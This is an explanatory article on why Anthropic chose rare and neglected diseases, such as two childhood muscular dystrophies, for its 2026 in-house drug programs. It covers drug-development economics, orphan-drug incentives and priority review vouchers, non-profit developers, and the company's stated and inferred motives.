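# Why Anthropic chose neglected diseases for its in-house drug discovery programs

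## The June 2026 announcement and the terms needed to follow it

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops and sells access to Claude, a family of language models. On 30 June 2026 the company said it would also look for new medicines itself, starting with diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. In October 2026 it named the first two, both rare muscular dystrophies of childhood (inherited diseases that weaken and waste the muscles), and disclosed that it had bought the one-person company behind the work.

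Other AI companies had entered drug research before Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-founded Isomorphic Labs with Alphabet for that purpose, and Insilico Medicine's whole business is AI-assisted drug discovery. Anthropic mainly sells a general-purpose model, and its customers include large drugmakers. The Verge called Anthropic's plan "one of the most direct public attempts by a major frontier AI company" to develop drugs, and pointed out that the company would now be selling software to potential competitors.

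### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced its plan for in-house drug discovery at The Briefing: AI for Science, a live-streamed event in San Francisco on Tuesday 30 June 2026, scheduled from 10:00 to 11:40 a.m. Pacific time. On the event page, *The Briefing* (2026), the company invited senior executives of drug and biotech firms and the heads of academic laboratories. The speakers included the chief executives of Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb. Press coverage continued through July.

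Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, announced, "We've decided to start running some drug programs ourselves," as quoted in WTOP's *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* places the announcement at 1:08:34 in the recording. A drug program is an organised effort to take one treatment idea for one disease towards approval.

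According to the statement, the programs would address neglected diseases, and the work would be preclinical, meaning research done on computers, in cells and in animals before any test in people. Kauderer-Abrams's main reason for the programs was that Anthropic could build better tools for drug researchers by doing drug research itself.

Most of the event was about a new product, Claude Science, a research workbench in which Claude models use scientific databases, software and computing power on a scientist's behalf. Anthropic's written announcement of the same day, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), describes the workbench at length and leaves out the drug programs. Some headlines conflated the two, including KFF Health News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science To Begin Developing Drugs Using AI* (2026) and Thairath Online's *Anthropic Launches Claude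 Science to Research Neglected Diseases Overlooked by Pharma Companies* (2026). Claude Science is software for outside scientists, available to anyone with a paid Claude plan, while the drug programs are Anthropic's own research. The health news outlet STAT published separate stories that day on the drug plan and the software, both listed by KFF Health News. Matthew Herper, who spoke at the event, wrote the software story with a colleague.

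Anthropic did not name any diseases or give a timetable or budget for the plan. The Verge asked which diseases would come first and whether other companies would handle laboratory work, animal testing, clinical trials or manufacturing, but got no reply. According to a CNBC report relayed by Thairath Online, Kauderer-Abrams also did not explain what would happen if a program produced a promising drug.

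That last omission matters more for neglected diseases than for others. A small biotech company with a good candidate for a common cancer can expect larger firms to bid for it and pay for the trials. Such a buyer is harder to find when drug companies have already decided that a disease will not repay the expense, so if a developer stops at the preclinical stage, its candidate may go no further.

### The sequence of events, October 2025 to October 2026

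The June statement fell in the middle of a year in which Anthropic moved from selling research tools to doing research.

- 20 October 2025: Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its product that connects to common laboratory software. SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as the company's first venture into the field. Kauderer-Abrams told CNBC at the time that he wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude.
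- April 2026: Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-person startup building AI tools for planning drug research, for roughly $400 million in stock, according to R&D World. The price first appeared in a report by Muppidi and Palazzolo, *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*, who had it from one person with knowledge of the deal.
- 30 June 2026: Kauderer-Abrams announced the in-house drug programs.
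- July 2026: Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a biotech company with a single full-time employee. The purchase stayed private until October, when DoNews' *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* gave the month.
- 18 September 2026: Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) revealed that the company had built a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed it.
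- 27 October 2026: Anthropic published *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which covers research partnerships with six outside organisations and the company's own programs for childhood muscular dystrophy. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest if the treatment keeps performing well, as 龙 reported in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*.

Anthropic chose a category of disease in June, but the two specific diseases came with Mithril, a company it acquired within about a month. Mithril's founder had picked both muscular dystrophies, and the company was already working on them when Anthropic bought it. DoNews reports that Mithril's two projects became Anthropic's first internal programs.

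### How a drug gets made

Drug development usually begins with a target, the molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug will act on. Researchers look for evidence that blocking, boosting or replacing that molecule would change the course of the disease. In an inherited disease, the faulty gene gives a strong lead because it shows which protein is missing or misshapen, though drugs may not be able to reach or replace that protein easily. In more common diseases with many causes, choosing the target is often the least certain step. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, said at the June event that confirming a target is the right one remains among the industry's hardest problems. MedCity News reported that he believes AI has largely not solved it.

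The second step is to find a molecule that acts on the target. Chemists can test large collections of existing compounds against the target and keep the ones that have an effect, or they can design a binder, a molecule, often a protein, made to attach to the target. Software now helps by predicting the shapes of proteins and how well two molecules will fit together.

The first molecule that works in a dish is rarely fit to be a medicine. It may attach too weakly to its target, break down within minutes, clump in the vial or damage the liver. In the long stage of improvement that follows, researchers repeatedly alter the molecule and test the new version, trading one property against another. Only a few versions go on to animal testing.

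Researchers first give a drug to animals that have some form of the disease, commonly mice with the same genetic fault, to see whether it helps. They then give it to healthy animals, usually of two species, to learn which doses cause harm and to find a safe starting dose for a human trial. Success in the first tests is little indication of whether the drug is safe. Noam Solomon, who heads the biotech company Immunai, described to CTech a sequence of tests in petri dishes, then in mice, "and eventually even in monkeys", and said that validating a target alone takes several years.

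Everything up to this point is preclinical. To go further in the United States, the developer must submit its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can stop a human trial before it starts. Trials then normally run in three phases:

1. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small group, typically a few dozen people and often healthy volunteers.
2. Phase 2 gives the drug to patients, up to a few hundred of them, to look for signs that it works and to settle the dose.
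3. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, enough to show whether the benefit is real and to expose the less common side effects.

Developers often can't recruit that many people for a rare disease, so they tend to enrol patients from the start and combine phases. If the results remain favourable, the company applies for approval, and the regulator decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients.

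Solomon said drugs take about a decade on average to get from the start of clinical development to FDA approval, cost around $2.7 billion, and fail in clinical trials more than 90% of the time. Cost estimates that large generally include the money spent on candidates that failed. Narasimhan gave similar figures at the June event, saying it takes about twelve years to get a drug candidate to approval and that around 8% succeed.

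Narasimhan also divided the twelve years by cause. He attributed about 60% to biology itself, meaning the time that experiments in cells, animals and people take to run, and the rest to finding information and organising the work. He expected AI to shorten the time spent on information and organisation but thought the industry was "stuck with" the biology, so he forecast seven or eight years in place of twelve. Sixty per cent of twelve years is a little over seven, so his forecast already assumes that AI removes nearly all the delay that does not come from biology, which makes it closer to the most that faster software could achieve than to a middle estimate.

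Solomon criticized Anthropic's announcement for dealing only with the first stage, the search for new targets and molecules. That description is slightly too narrow, since preclinical work includes animal tests, and Mithril's treatment had reached mice by October. But he was right about where the plan stopped, because the work Anthropic described in June ends before human trials, with most of the twelve years still to run.

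### Neglected, tropical and rare diseases

"Neglected disease" has an older use in global health, where it usually means the neglected tropical diseases, a group of more than twenty conditions that the World Health Organization lists because they chiefly affect poor populations. Most are infections, such as sleeping sickness, leprosy and river blindness, but the list also includes snakebite. Many of these conditions are very common, and intestinal worms alone infect more than a billion people. Drug companies have little reason to develop treatments because the people who need them cannot pay much.

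A rare disease is one with few patients, whatever their income. US law generally defines it as a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and the European Union as one affecting no more than 5 in 10,000. US law also counts a more common disease as rare if a company has no reasonable expectation of recovering the cost of a drug from its US sales.

That second branch is close to what Anthropic means by "neglected". Accounts of the June announcement use different wording but agree that the test is commercial. The Decoder describes these as diseases that the traditional industry considers unprofitable. CNBC, as relayed by Thairath Online, describes them as diseases that most large drug companies judge commercially unviable. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026), drawing on STAT, mentions rare and "neglected" diseases together and explains the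 second term as conditions that have not traditionally attracted drug companies. None of these accounts includes poverty, climate or infection in the definition. A neglected disease in this sense has too little expected revenue to attract commercial drug development.

KFF Health News, summarizing the STAT coverage, describes the diseases slightly differently, as ones that Anthropic's pharmaceutical customers are not targeting. The two descriptions usually cover the same diseases, but not always. A treatment might promise a decent return even though no Anthropic customer is working on the disease, or a large firm might keep a small program for a disease on which it expects to lose money. The first description concerns patients whom the market has failed, while KFF's concerns Anthropic's relations with the companies that buy its software.

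The commercial definition covers the neglected tropical diseases, many rare diseases, and some problems that are neither, such as infections that resist existing antibiotics. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve, so these drugs sell poorly however useful they are. The definition does not cover every rare disease. For example, Biogen, Novartis and Roche all sell treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, often from infancy. Novartis's gene therapy went on sale in the United States in 2019 at about $2.1 million per patient.

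Anthropic leaned towards rare inherited diseases within this wide category from the start. At the June event, according to The Decoder, the company said Claude had worked through a hundred rare genetic diseases in less than an hour and picked out 32 candidates to screen by computer. In July it opened a grant program for outside research on rare genetic diseases, offering each selected applicant $50,000 in Claude credits. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes the company's stated aim of taking AI to "areas that might not emerge naturally through market forces". The two muscular dystrophies that followed in October are also rare inherited diseases, and neither is on the World Health Organization's list.

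Because the definition depends on expected revenue, a disease can leave the category even if just as many people have it. A higher price, a public subsidy or a cheaper way to find drugs could each be enough.

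## Why drug companies leave some diseases without treatments

A company deciding whether to develop a drug compares what it can expect to earn with what it can expect to spend. Real financial models are long, but their core fits on one line:

Expected value = (probability of approval × discounted lifetime revenue) − expected development cost

If the result is negative, the company would do better to put its money elsewhere, however promising the science.

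The probability of approval is the chance that a candidate entering human trials reaches the market. Lifetime revenue is the number of patients, times the share who get the drug, times the yearly price, times the years of exclusivity, when patents or regulators keep copies off the market. Companies discount later sales because money received sooner can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10.5% a year, a dollar of sales ten years after launch is worth about 37 cents at launch, and ten years of steady sales are worth about six years' sales received at launch.

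Expected development cost is an average over all candidates, including the many that fail before the most expensive trials. It also includes the return investors give up while they wait. Failures and forgone returns account for most of the disagreement about what a drug costs. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts direct spending on a successful drug at $172.7 million, which rises to $515.8 million with the cost of failures and to $879.3 million with the cost of capital as well. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) found a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs approved in 2019. Leaving out two of the drugs cut the mean by about a quarter. The $2.7 billion that Noam Solomon quoted to CTech is close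 to an older estimate based on confidential figures from ten companies, which outsiders can't check.

### A rare disease beside a common one

Suppose one company is considering a drug for an inherited disease that affects five people per million, and another is considering a drug for a common disease that affects 2,000 per million. Both plan to sell only in the United States, which has about 340 million people. What would each have to charge to break even?

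The costs and success rates below come from *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs* (Jayasundara, Hollis and colleagues, 2019). It compares 100 orphan drugs, the legal term for drugs for rare diseases, with 100 others, all approved between 2000 and 2015. The remaining inputs come from *Establishing a reasonable price for an orphan drug* (Berdud, Drummond and Towse, 2020). It assumes an average patient population of 2,000 per million for a non-orphan drug and ten years between launch and patent expiry. It also assumes that an orphan drug reaches all its patients, while a drug for a common disease loses half of them to competitors.

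| | Rare inherited disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| US patients | 1,700 | 680,000 |
| Patients treated | 1,700 | 340,000 |
| Expected clinical cost per candidate | $95.9 million | $43.1 million |
| Probability of approval | 32.9% | 10.4% |
| Revenue needed per approved drug | $291 million | $412 million |
| Discounted revenue needed per treated patient | $171,000 | $1,210 |
| Break-even price per patient per year | $28,500 | $202 |
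| The same, if cost halves | $14,200 | $101 |
| The same, if success doubles at no extra cost | $14,200 | $101 |

Dividing the expected cost by the probability of approval gives the revenue each approved drug must bring in to pay for itself and for the drugs that fail. Dividing that revenue by the number of patients treated, and then by about six, the discounted equivalent of ten years, gives the yearly price per patient.

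The rare-disease drug costs less per approval. Its phase 3 trials cost about half as much because they enrol fewer people, and its candidates succeed about three times as often. The cost per candidate is higher, partly because more candidates reach the expensive phases and partly because the trials last nearly twice as long. The 140-fold price gap therefore comes entirely from the number of patients.

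Both prices are too low, since the table counts only human trials and uses 2013 dollars. Sertkaya and colleagues attribute about 40% of full development cost to the work before human trials. Berdud and colleagues cite an estimate that research and development makes up 34% of what a company spends on a drug over its life, with the rest going to manufacturing, marketing and distribution. Inflation has also raised prices by roughly 40% since 2013. Together these adjustments multiply the break-even prices by about seven, to around $200,000 a year for the rare disease and $1,400 for the common one. The scaling is crude, and either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

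Even so, $200,000 is an ordinary price for a new American drug. Reuters' *US prices for new drugs fell in 2025* (2026) reports a median annual list price of $216,000 for drugs approved in 2025. Forzinity, a treatment for the rare genetic disorder Barth syndrome, costs nearly $800,000 a year. On these figures, a drug for a disease with five patients per million would roughly break even at the median price. At Forzinity's price, the break-even point is a little over one patient per million. A drug for a disease with one patient per two million would need to cost about $2 million a year to break even. Sales in other rich countries would add revenue, but companies receive less than the list price after discounts.

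The success rate may also be too high for some rare diseases. Jayasundara and colleagues used an average for orphan drugs that companies had already judged worth testing, and drugs for a disease with poorly understood biology would probably fail more often. When they reduced the orphan drugs' chances of passing each phase by a fifth, the clinical cost per approval rose from $291 million to $527 million, more than for a common disease. That would raise the table's $28,500 to about $51,500.

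Doubling the success rate without raising costs is nearly impossible, so it would probably lower the break-even price less than halving the cost would. The table shows the same price for both because the break-even price depends only on the ratio of cost to success rate. About half the common-disease drugs that enter phase 3 are approved, so doubling the success rate at that stage would require every one of them to succeed. If better candidates instead doubled the share reaching phase 3, from 20.9% to 41.8%, and the phase 3 success rate stayed the same, the company would win twice as many approvals but pay for twice as many phase 3 trials. The break-even price would fall from $202 to about $168. For a rare disease, doubling the success rate to 66% would also require more candidates to get through phase 2, and the company would have to pay for more phase 3 trials.

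### Few patients, or patients who cannot pay

A company can make up for a small number of patients by charging a high price, if insurers or governments will pay it. In September 2026 Ultragenyx set a list price of $3.95 million for Fayuvi, the first treatment for children with Sanfilippo syndrome type A (Adamou, 2026, *Ultragenyx sets $3.95m list price for fatal rare disease therapy*). More than half of US drug approvals in 2025 were for rare diseases, according to Reuters. The rare diseases left without treatments tend to be the rarest, or those with no obvious drug target.

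Willingness to pay also varies by country. England's health service judges drugs by their cost per extra year of life in full health. When Berdud and colleagues wrote, the normal threshold was about £20,000, and the maximum for very rare diseases was £300,000. They calculated that this maximum would give a company the industry's average return on a disease with about 64 patients per million. For a disease with 20 patients per million, the threshold would have to be about £937,000 to give the same return. Developers of rare-disease drugs therefore depend heavily on American prices.

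Neglected tropical diseases affect many people, but there is little money to pay for drugs. Drugs against infections are the cheapest kind to develop. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate the cost at $378.7 million, including failures and the cost of capital, which is less than half the average for all drugs, so high development costs are not the obstacle.

In an invented example, a million people a year need such a drug, and their health services can pay $5 a course. Ten years of sales would have a present value of about $30 million. To recover the $378.7 million development cost, the company would have to charge $63 a course. Work before human trials makes up about 36% of the cost of developing an anti-infective drug, so even if software made that work free, the company would have to charge $40 to break even.

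Cheaper discovery therefore does more to attract commercial investment to rare diseases than to tropical ones. If preclinical work were free, the break-even point in the earlier example would fall from five patients per million to about three, and diseases in between would become profitable to treat. Savings on preclinical work alone could not lower it further. The estimate of three is weak because Sertkaya and colleagues derived the preclinical share of costs from an older study's ratio. AI could help more if it also raised success rates in trials.

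Preclinical work is only 6.8% of direct spending on a successful drug. Its share rises to 27% when the many candidates that fail are included, and to about 40% with the cost of capital, because companies wait longest to recover this early spending. Faster preclinical work would therefore save some money by shortening that wait, even if each experiment cost the same.

Any saving is useful to a charity or government that expects no revenue, even if a treatment could never make a profit, because money saved on one tropical disease can go towards another.

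### Orphan-drug incentives and vouchers

Congress tried to make treatments for rare diseases more profitable with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. The act gave developers a tax credit for half the cost of their human trials, which Congress reduced to a quarter starting in 2018. It also bars the FDA for seven years from approving another company's version of the same drug for the same use, which protects revenue when a patent is weak or close to expiry.

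In February 2026 Congress limited this protection to the particular use that the FDA approved, overriding an appeals court ruling that had extended it to the whole disease (Wilson Sonsini, *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*). A competitor can now seek approval for the same drug in a different group of patients with that disease.

Both incentives are most useful to the companies that need them least, because a tax credit is worth little to a small company until it has taxable profit, and exclusivity is worth only as much as the sales it protects. Geoffrey Joyce of the University of Southern California told Reuters that the incentives were "wise public policy" but that drugmakers had "gamed" them by first seeking approval for a rare disease when a drug would work for many conditions. The campaign group Patients for Affordable Drugs (2026) makes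 a related complaint about the ORPHAN Cures Act, which delays Medicare price negotiation for drugs first approved for rare diseases. The group says the law kept Keytruda and Opdivo, both cancer drugs with huge sales, out of the 2026 round of negotiations.

A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug receives a priority review voucher, which shortens the FDA's review of another drug from ten months to six. The company can use the voucher itself or sell it for a lump sum. Large companies pay well for vouchers because four extra months of sales of a major drug can be worth a great deal. Congress created the first voucher program in 2007 for tropical diseases, with no expiry date, and added one for rare childhood diseases in 2012.

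The childhood program lapsed in December 2024, and Congress revived it in a spending law signed on 3 February 2026. The FDA can now issue the program's vouchers until 30 September 2029, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. The Government Accountability Office must study how well the vouchers work. The FDA has asked Congress to make the program permanent. Snow and Valentine (2026), in *Enough Will They-Won't They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs*, say that many of their law firm's clients struggled to raise money as an earlier deadline approached, and that some companies hurried their applications to beat it.

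Drug development takes ten to fifteen years, so a company starting now can't count on a voucher that expires in three years. Anthropic's two muscular dystrophy programs are at least two years from human trials, so they would almost certainly need Congress to renew the vouchers again.

The FDA also had another scheme, the commissioner's vouchers, which recipients could not sell. The agency paused that scheme in November 2026 after experts had repeatedly questioned how it chose recipients, as Barrie (2026) reported in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*. A different law authorizes the childhood vouchers.

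Vouchers for childhood diseases were selling for around $200 million in 2026. Ultragenyx agreed in October to sell the one it had earned with Fayuvi for $203 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Ultragenyx to sell FDA rare pediatric disease PRV for $203M in cash* (2026). Egetis Therapeutics got $190 million for another, though it owes about half the net proceeds to former owners of a company it had bought. In the worked example, bringing one rare-disease drug to approval costs roughly $690 million in 2026 dollars, including preclinical work, so a $200 million voucher would cover a little under a third. A voucher's price does not depend on the number of patients, so it is most valuable for the rarest diseases.

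NORD (2025), an American organisation for people with rare disorders, counts 63 vouchers for childhood diseases, linked to treatments for 47 diseases. We can't tell from that count how many of the treatments companies would have developed without the vouchers. *A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reports that investment in rare-disease biotech companies has risen since the renewal, but the timing alone does not prove that the vouchers caused the rise.

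### Acoziborole and the non-profit developers

Vouchers reward the approval of a drug for a tropical disease, but someone still has to make and supply the drug afterwards. This was a problem for sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection spread by tsetse flies that is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The maker of a safer drug had stopped producing it in 1995 because it was unprofitable, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*. The company had already discovered and developed that drug, so cheaper discovery would have made no difference.

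Around 2000, donors and health organisations set up about a dozen non-profit partnerships to develop medicines that had no commercial market. One of them, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), raises grants from governments and foundations and works with drug companies that contribute compounds, expertise or manufacturing. The donors pay the development cost and ask for no revenue in return. DNDi says it has delivered seventeen treatments.

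A safer drug combination for sleeping sickness arrived in 2009, followed in 2018 by fexinidazole, a ten-day course of pills. Patients in the most advanced stage could still need several days in hospital for injections, according to GHTC's *Research Roundup* (2026). DNDi and the French drugmaker Sanofi then developed acoziborole, a single dose of three tablets.

DNDi tested acoziborole in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea, while Sanofi handled the applications to regulators. MSF South Asia's *Breakthrough sleeping sickness drug approved for DNDi* reports that treatment succeeded in up to 96% of patients eighteen months later, across both stages of sleeping sickness. The European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion in February 2026, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has about two thirds of all cases, approved the drug in June. Other countries must each complete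 their own approval. For now the drug is for people aged 12 or over who weigh at least 40 kilograms, so young children still need another treatment.

Sanofi will make the acoziborole tablets and donate them through the World Health Organization, and patients will pay nothing. No ordinary market would support the drug. Pharmacally's *CHMP Backs Single-Dose Acoziborole to End Gambiense Sleeping Sickness Era* gives an estimated 300,000 cases of sleeping sickness in 1998 and fewer than 600 in 2024. Each improvement in treatment has left fewer patients to sell to, but eliminating the disease still requires new drugs and people to deliver them. In AlphaGalileo's *Why sleeping sickness pill is raising hopes in Africa*, a researcher on the acoziborole trial described the difficulty of reaching patients in places with bad roads and no internet. Software for designing molecules does little to reduce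 the cost of reaching them.

The donors are now cutting back. Anderson reports that funding for the non-profit partnerships' work on neglected diseases fell for five years in a row, to a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation, by far their largest backer, then cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024. Britain, their largest government funder, raised its contribution by 55% from $40 million that year. But it is now reducing its aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027. DNDi spent 23% less on research in 2025 than the year before, and Germany plans further cuts to global health in its 2027 budget.

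At the World Health Summit in Berlin in autumn 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior official in Germany's research ministry, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal". She also told them that good work would no longer guarantee them funding.

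## The reasons Anthropic gives for choosing these diseases

Anthropic's executives have given three reasons for working on diseases that drug companies avoid: the patients have few other hopes, running drug programs will improve Claude, and the work keeps Anthropic out of its customers' markets. Some commentators add a fourth, that rare inherited diseases have simpler biology. These reasons are compatible, but each would favor a somewhat different set of diseases, so Anthropic's choices and deals since June give some idea of how much each matters.

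### Patients whom drug companies do not serve

Anthropic's humanitarian reason is that a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) can put patients first when it chooses projects, so it can take on diseases that commercial markets overlook. A spokesperson gave this reason to CNBC, according to Thairath Online.

If this were the main reason, Anthropic would presumably compare diseases by how many people it could help, how badly off they are and how likely a treatment is to work. It already uses a similar rule elsewhere. *Beneficial Deployments*, which covers Anthropic's work in health, science, education and economic opportunity, describes choosing fields with "the greatest combination of near-term tractability and humanitarian benefit".

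The two muscular dystrophies might pass such a test, since they are severe and have known genetic causes, but they affect very few children. Developing a drug for a tropical infection that has no good treatment could bring far more benefit for the same effort. There is no sign that Anthropic made this comparison. It got the programs through Mithril, whose founder had already chosen the diseases.

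Mithril also had backing from Atlas Venture, a life sciences venture capital firm, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) in *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了*. Venture capital firms invest to make a return, so at least one investor thought the programs might be profitable, perhaps through a priority review voucher or a sale to a larger company. Large drugmakers may still have had no interest in the two diseases, but Mithril was already trying to treat them.

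Anthropic's other health work fits the humanitarian reason better. Anthropic (2026) wants to use its July grants for rare genetic diseases to build a community of researchers. Half the program is for basic research and half for clinical drug development, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The company also has a partnership with the Gates Foundation. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic joins Gates Foundation on $200m health AI pledge* lists the planned projects, which include research on neglected diseases, a search for drugs against pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy) and better forecasts of where malaria and tuberculosis treatments should go. Anthropic therefore helps other organisations research diseases of poverty, while its own first drug programs are for rare inherited diseases.

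A commitment on price or supply would be stronger evidence than any of this. In June, Kauderer-Abrams did not explain what would happen to a promising drug. In October, according to 龙, Anthropic said it would extend Claude's involvement to human trials. That does not settle who would pay for the trials or how much families or insurers would pay for the treatment.

### Learning by running drug programs

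Kauderer-Abrams emphasized learning most. In Thairath Online's account of the CNBC report, he said Anthropic believed strongly in tight feedback loops (short cycles of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it). He also said nothing could replace hands-on experience. Anthropic has since repeated the argument. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" to find the bottlenecks.

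The argument is plausible because many problems in drug research would never appear in a written test of a language model. A protein that looks good on a computer may clump in the vial, or a laboratory may deliver its results three weeks late and in the wrong format. If Anthropic owns the program, its engineers can look at every failure, change Claude and try again, whereas a client might show them only the part of the work it wanted help with.

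Anthropic's actions largely fit this reason. It built a wet lab and told investors in its prospectus that it was developing AI agents to support scientists through the stages of drug development, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购*. In its October report, Anthropic wrote that it had learned from its partnerships and its own programs how it would "need to improve Claude further".

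Mithril fits especially well because it was a small example of the way of working Anthropic hopes to sell. When Anthropic bought it, Mithril had two programs and one full-time employee. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, track schedules, organise contracts and draft emails, according to 字母榜. Kauderer-Abrams said in pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* that within a handful of years he expected one or a few skilled people to run ten or twenty drug programs with the help of AI agents.

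It is less clear how much the company needs programs of its own. Its six research partners already give it experience in designing molecules, checking manufacturing documents and planning trials. With its own programs, it is also free to reuse all the data and can follow one treatment from start to finish. Those advantages are real, but perhaps smaller than Kauderer-Abrams implies.

A wish to learn would not lead Anthropic to neglected diseases either. A lung cancer program would teach the company just as much about designing antibodies or managing laboratories, and the lessons would be closer to its customers' work. Inherited diseases give Anthropic less practice at choosing a target, because the faulty gene already suggests one, and small trials teach little about recruiting thousands of patients.

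Inherited diseases can give faster feedback, because researchers can often test a treatment in mice with the same genetic fault. This is a good reason to choose a disease with a single genetic cause, but it doesn't explain choosing a neglected one. It applies equally to spinal muscular atrophy, for which three large companies already sell treatments.

### Staying out of customers' markets

Anthropic's executives said focusing on rare and neglected diseases lets the company avoid competing directly with its pharmaceutical customers, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Kauderer-Abrams and Jonah Cool, Anthropic's head of life sciences partnerships, both said the company aims to work with the industry. According to Thairath Online, Cool said Anthropic would develop treatments for neglected diseases while continuing to supply drug developers with AI tools.

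This reason does favor neglected diseases in particular. A company that wants to learn from drug development without upsetting the drugmakers it sells to will look for diseases they aren't working on. It will avoid cancer and obesity, however much it could learn there, and might drop a disease if an important customer became interested in it.

Anthropic has a lot of business to protect. Yicai reports from the prospectus that nine of the world's ten largest drugmakers were customers as of 30 September 2026, and that each had paid at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months. Together they paid at least $900,000, but Anthropic does not disclose its life sciences revenue separately. The possible market is much larger. According to The Decoder, Narasimhan said at the June event that the big drug companies together spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development. One per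 cent of that would be $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year. By comparison, the voucher that might come with a treatment for a rare childhood disease would bring in about $200 million from a one-time sale.

Kauderer-Abrams hopes Claude will become as widely used in life science as it is in coding, according to SiliconANGLE. Losing the trust of large drugmakers would cost Anthropic far more than one rare-disease drug could earn.

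The two muscular dystrophies fit this reason well because Anthropic's customers are not pursuing them, though at least one customer has invested heavily in the same field. In October 2025 Novartis agreed to pay about $12 billion for Avidity Biosciences, which was developing drugs for three other muscular dystrophies.

### The argument from simpler biology

Many rare diseases result from a fault in one gene. LoveMyTool (2026), a technology blog, contrasts them with diabetes and heart disease, in which many genes, tissues and environmental factors interact. On this argument, Anthropic chose rare diseases because they are easier scientific problems.

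The blog presents the argument as its own and attributes only the commercial reasoning to Kauderer-Abrams and Cool. Reports of the June event by The Decoder, Thairath Online and ASCO AI in Oncology do not attribute the argument to any Anthropic executive either. The argument seems to be the commentators' explanation, although Anthropic's scientists may well agree with it.

Anthropic made a different scientific argument when it announced its grants in July, saying that AI could read medical databases, patient registries and raw public data and identify diseases with similar mechanisms faster and on a larger scale than other methods (Clinical Research News, *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants*, 2026). There are thousands of rare diseases, and few researchers know more than a handful of them well. If two diseases damage the body in the same way, one treatment idea might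 work for both, which would spread the cost of research over more patients. Both diseases in Mithril's programs, for example, break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them, and Tranbarger is using the same kind of antibody against each.

The argument from simpler biology also has some support, since drugs for rare diseases succeed more often in human trials, although not all of those diseases have a single genetic cause. But knowing the cause of a disease does not always lead quickly to a treatment. Researchers identified the gene behind LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, one of the two diseases Anthropic chose, in the mid-1990s, and patients still have no approved drug that treats the underlying fault.

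Four kinds of disease help to separate the reasons:

| | Would help patients without a good treatment | Would teach Anthropic about drug research | Avoids customers' markets | Has a single genetic cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| A tropical infection with no good drug | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
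| Lung cancer | Partly | Yes | No | No |

LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy satisfies every reason, so its selection reveals little about which one mattered most. The diseases Anthropic left out, such as spinal muscular atrophy and lung cancer, are more informative. Only the wish to avoid competing with customers clearly rules out both. Patient benefit is a weaker reason to exclude them, because many people with either disease still need better treatments than the existing drugs.

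The lack of a program for a tropical infection is harder to explain, since such a program would help more patients and bother few customers. Perhaps Anthropic does prefer diseases with one genetic cause, or perhaps Mithril happened to be for sale. Anthropic has only two programs and acquired both in one purchase, which is too little evidence to tell.

### Investors and public image

Anthropic also had reasons to want good news about medicine. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) cites an August Wall Street Journal report that the company was talking about a bigger push into health care and biology to strengthen investors' confidence before its stock market listing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that he hoped for "some early glimmers in the coming months". According to Yicai, the company then published its October results in the same week it submitted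 its prospectus.

This could explain the timing of the publicity, and a treatment for sick children is good publicity. It explains the choice of disease less well, since a cancer drug with billions of dollars in possible sales would probably impress investors more. Anthropic also bought Coefficient Bio in April and announced the drug programs in June, before the reported effort to reassure investors. But a listing takes many months to prepare, so those dates don't rule out an earlier interest in what investors would think.

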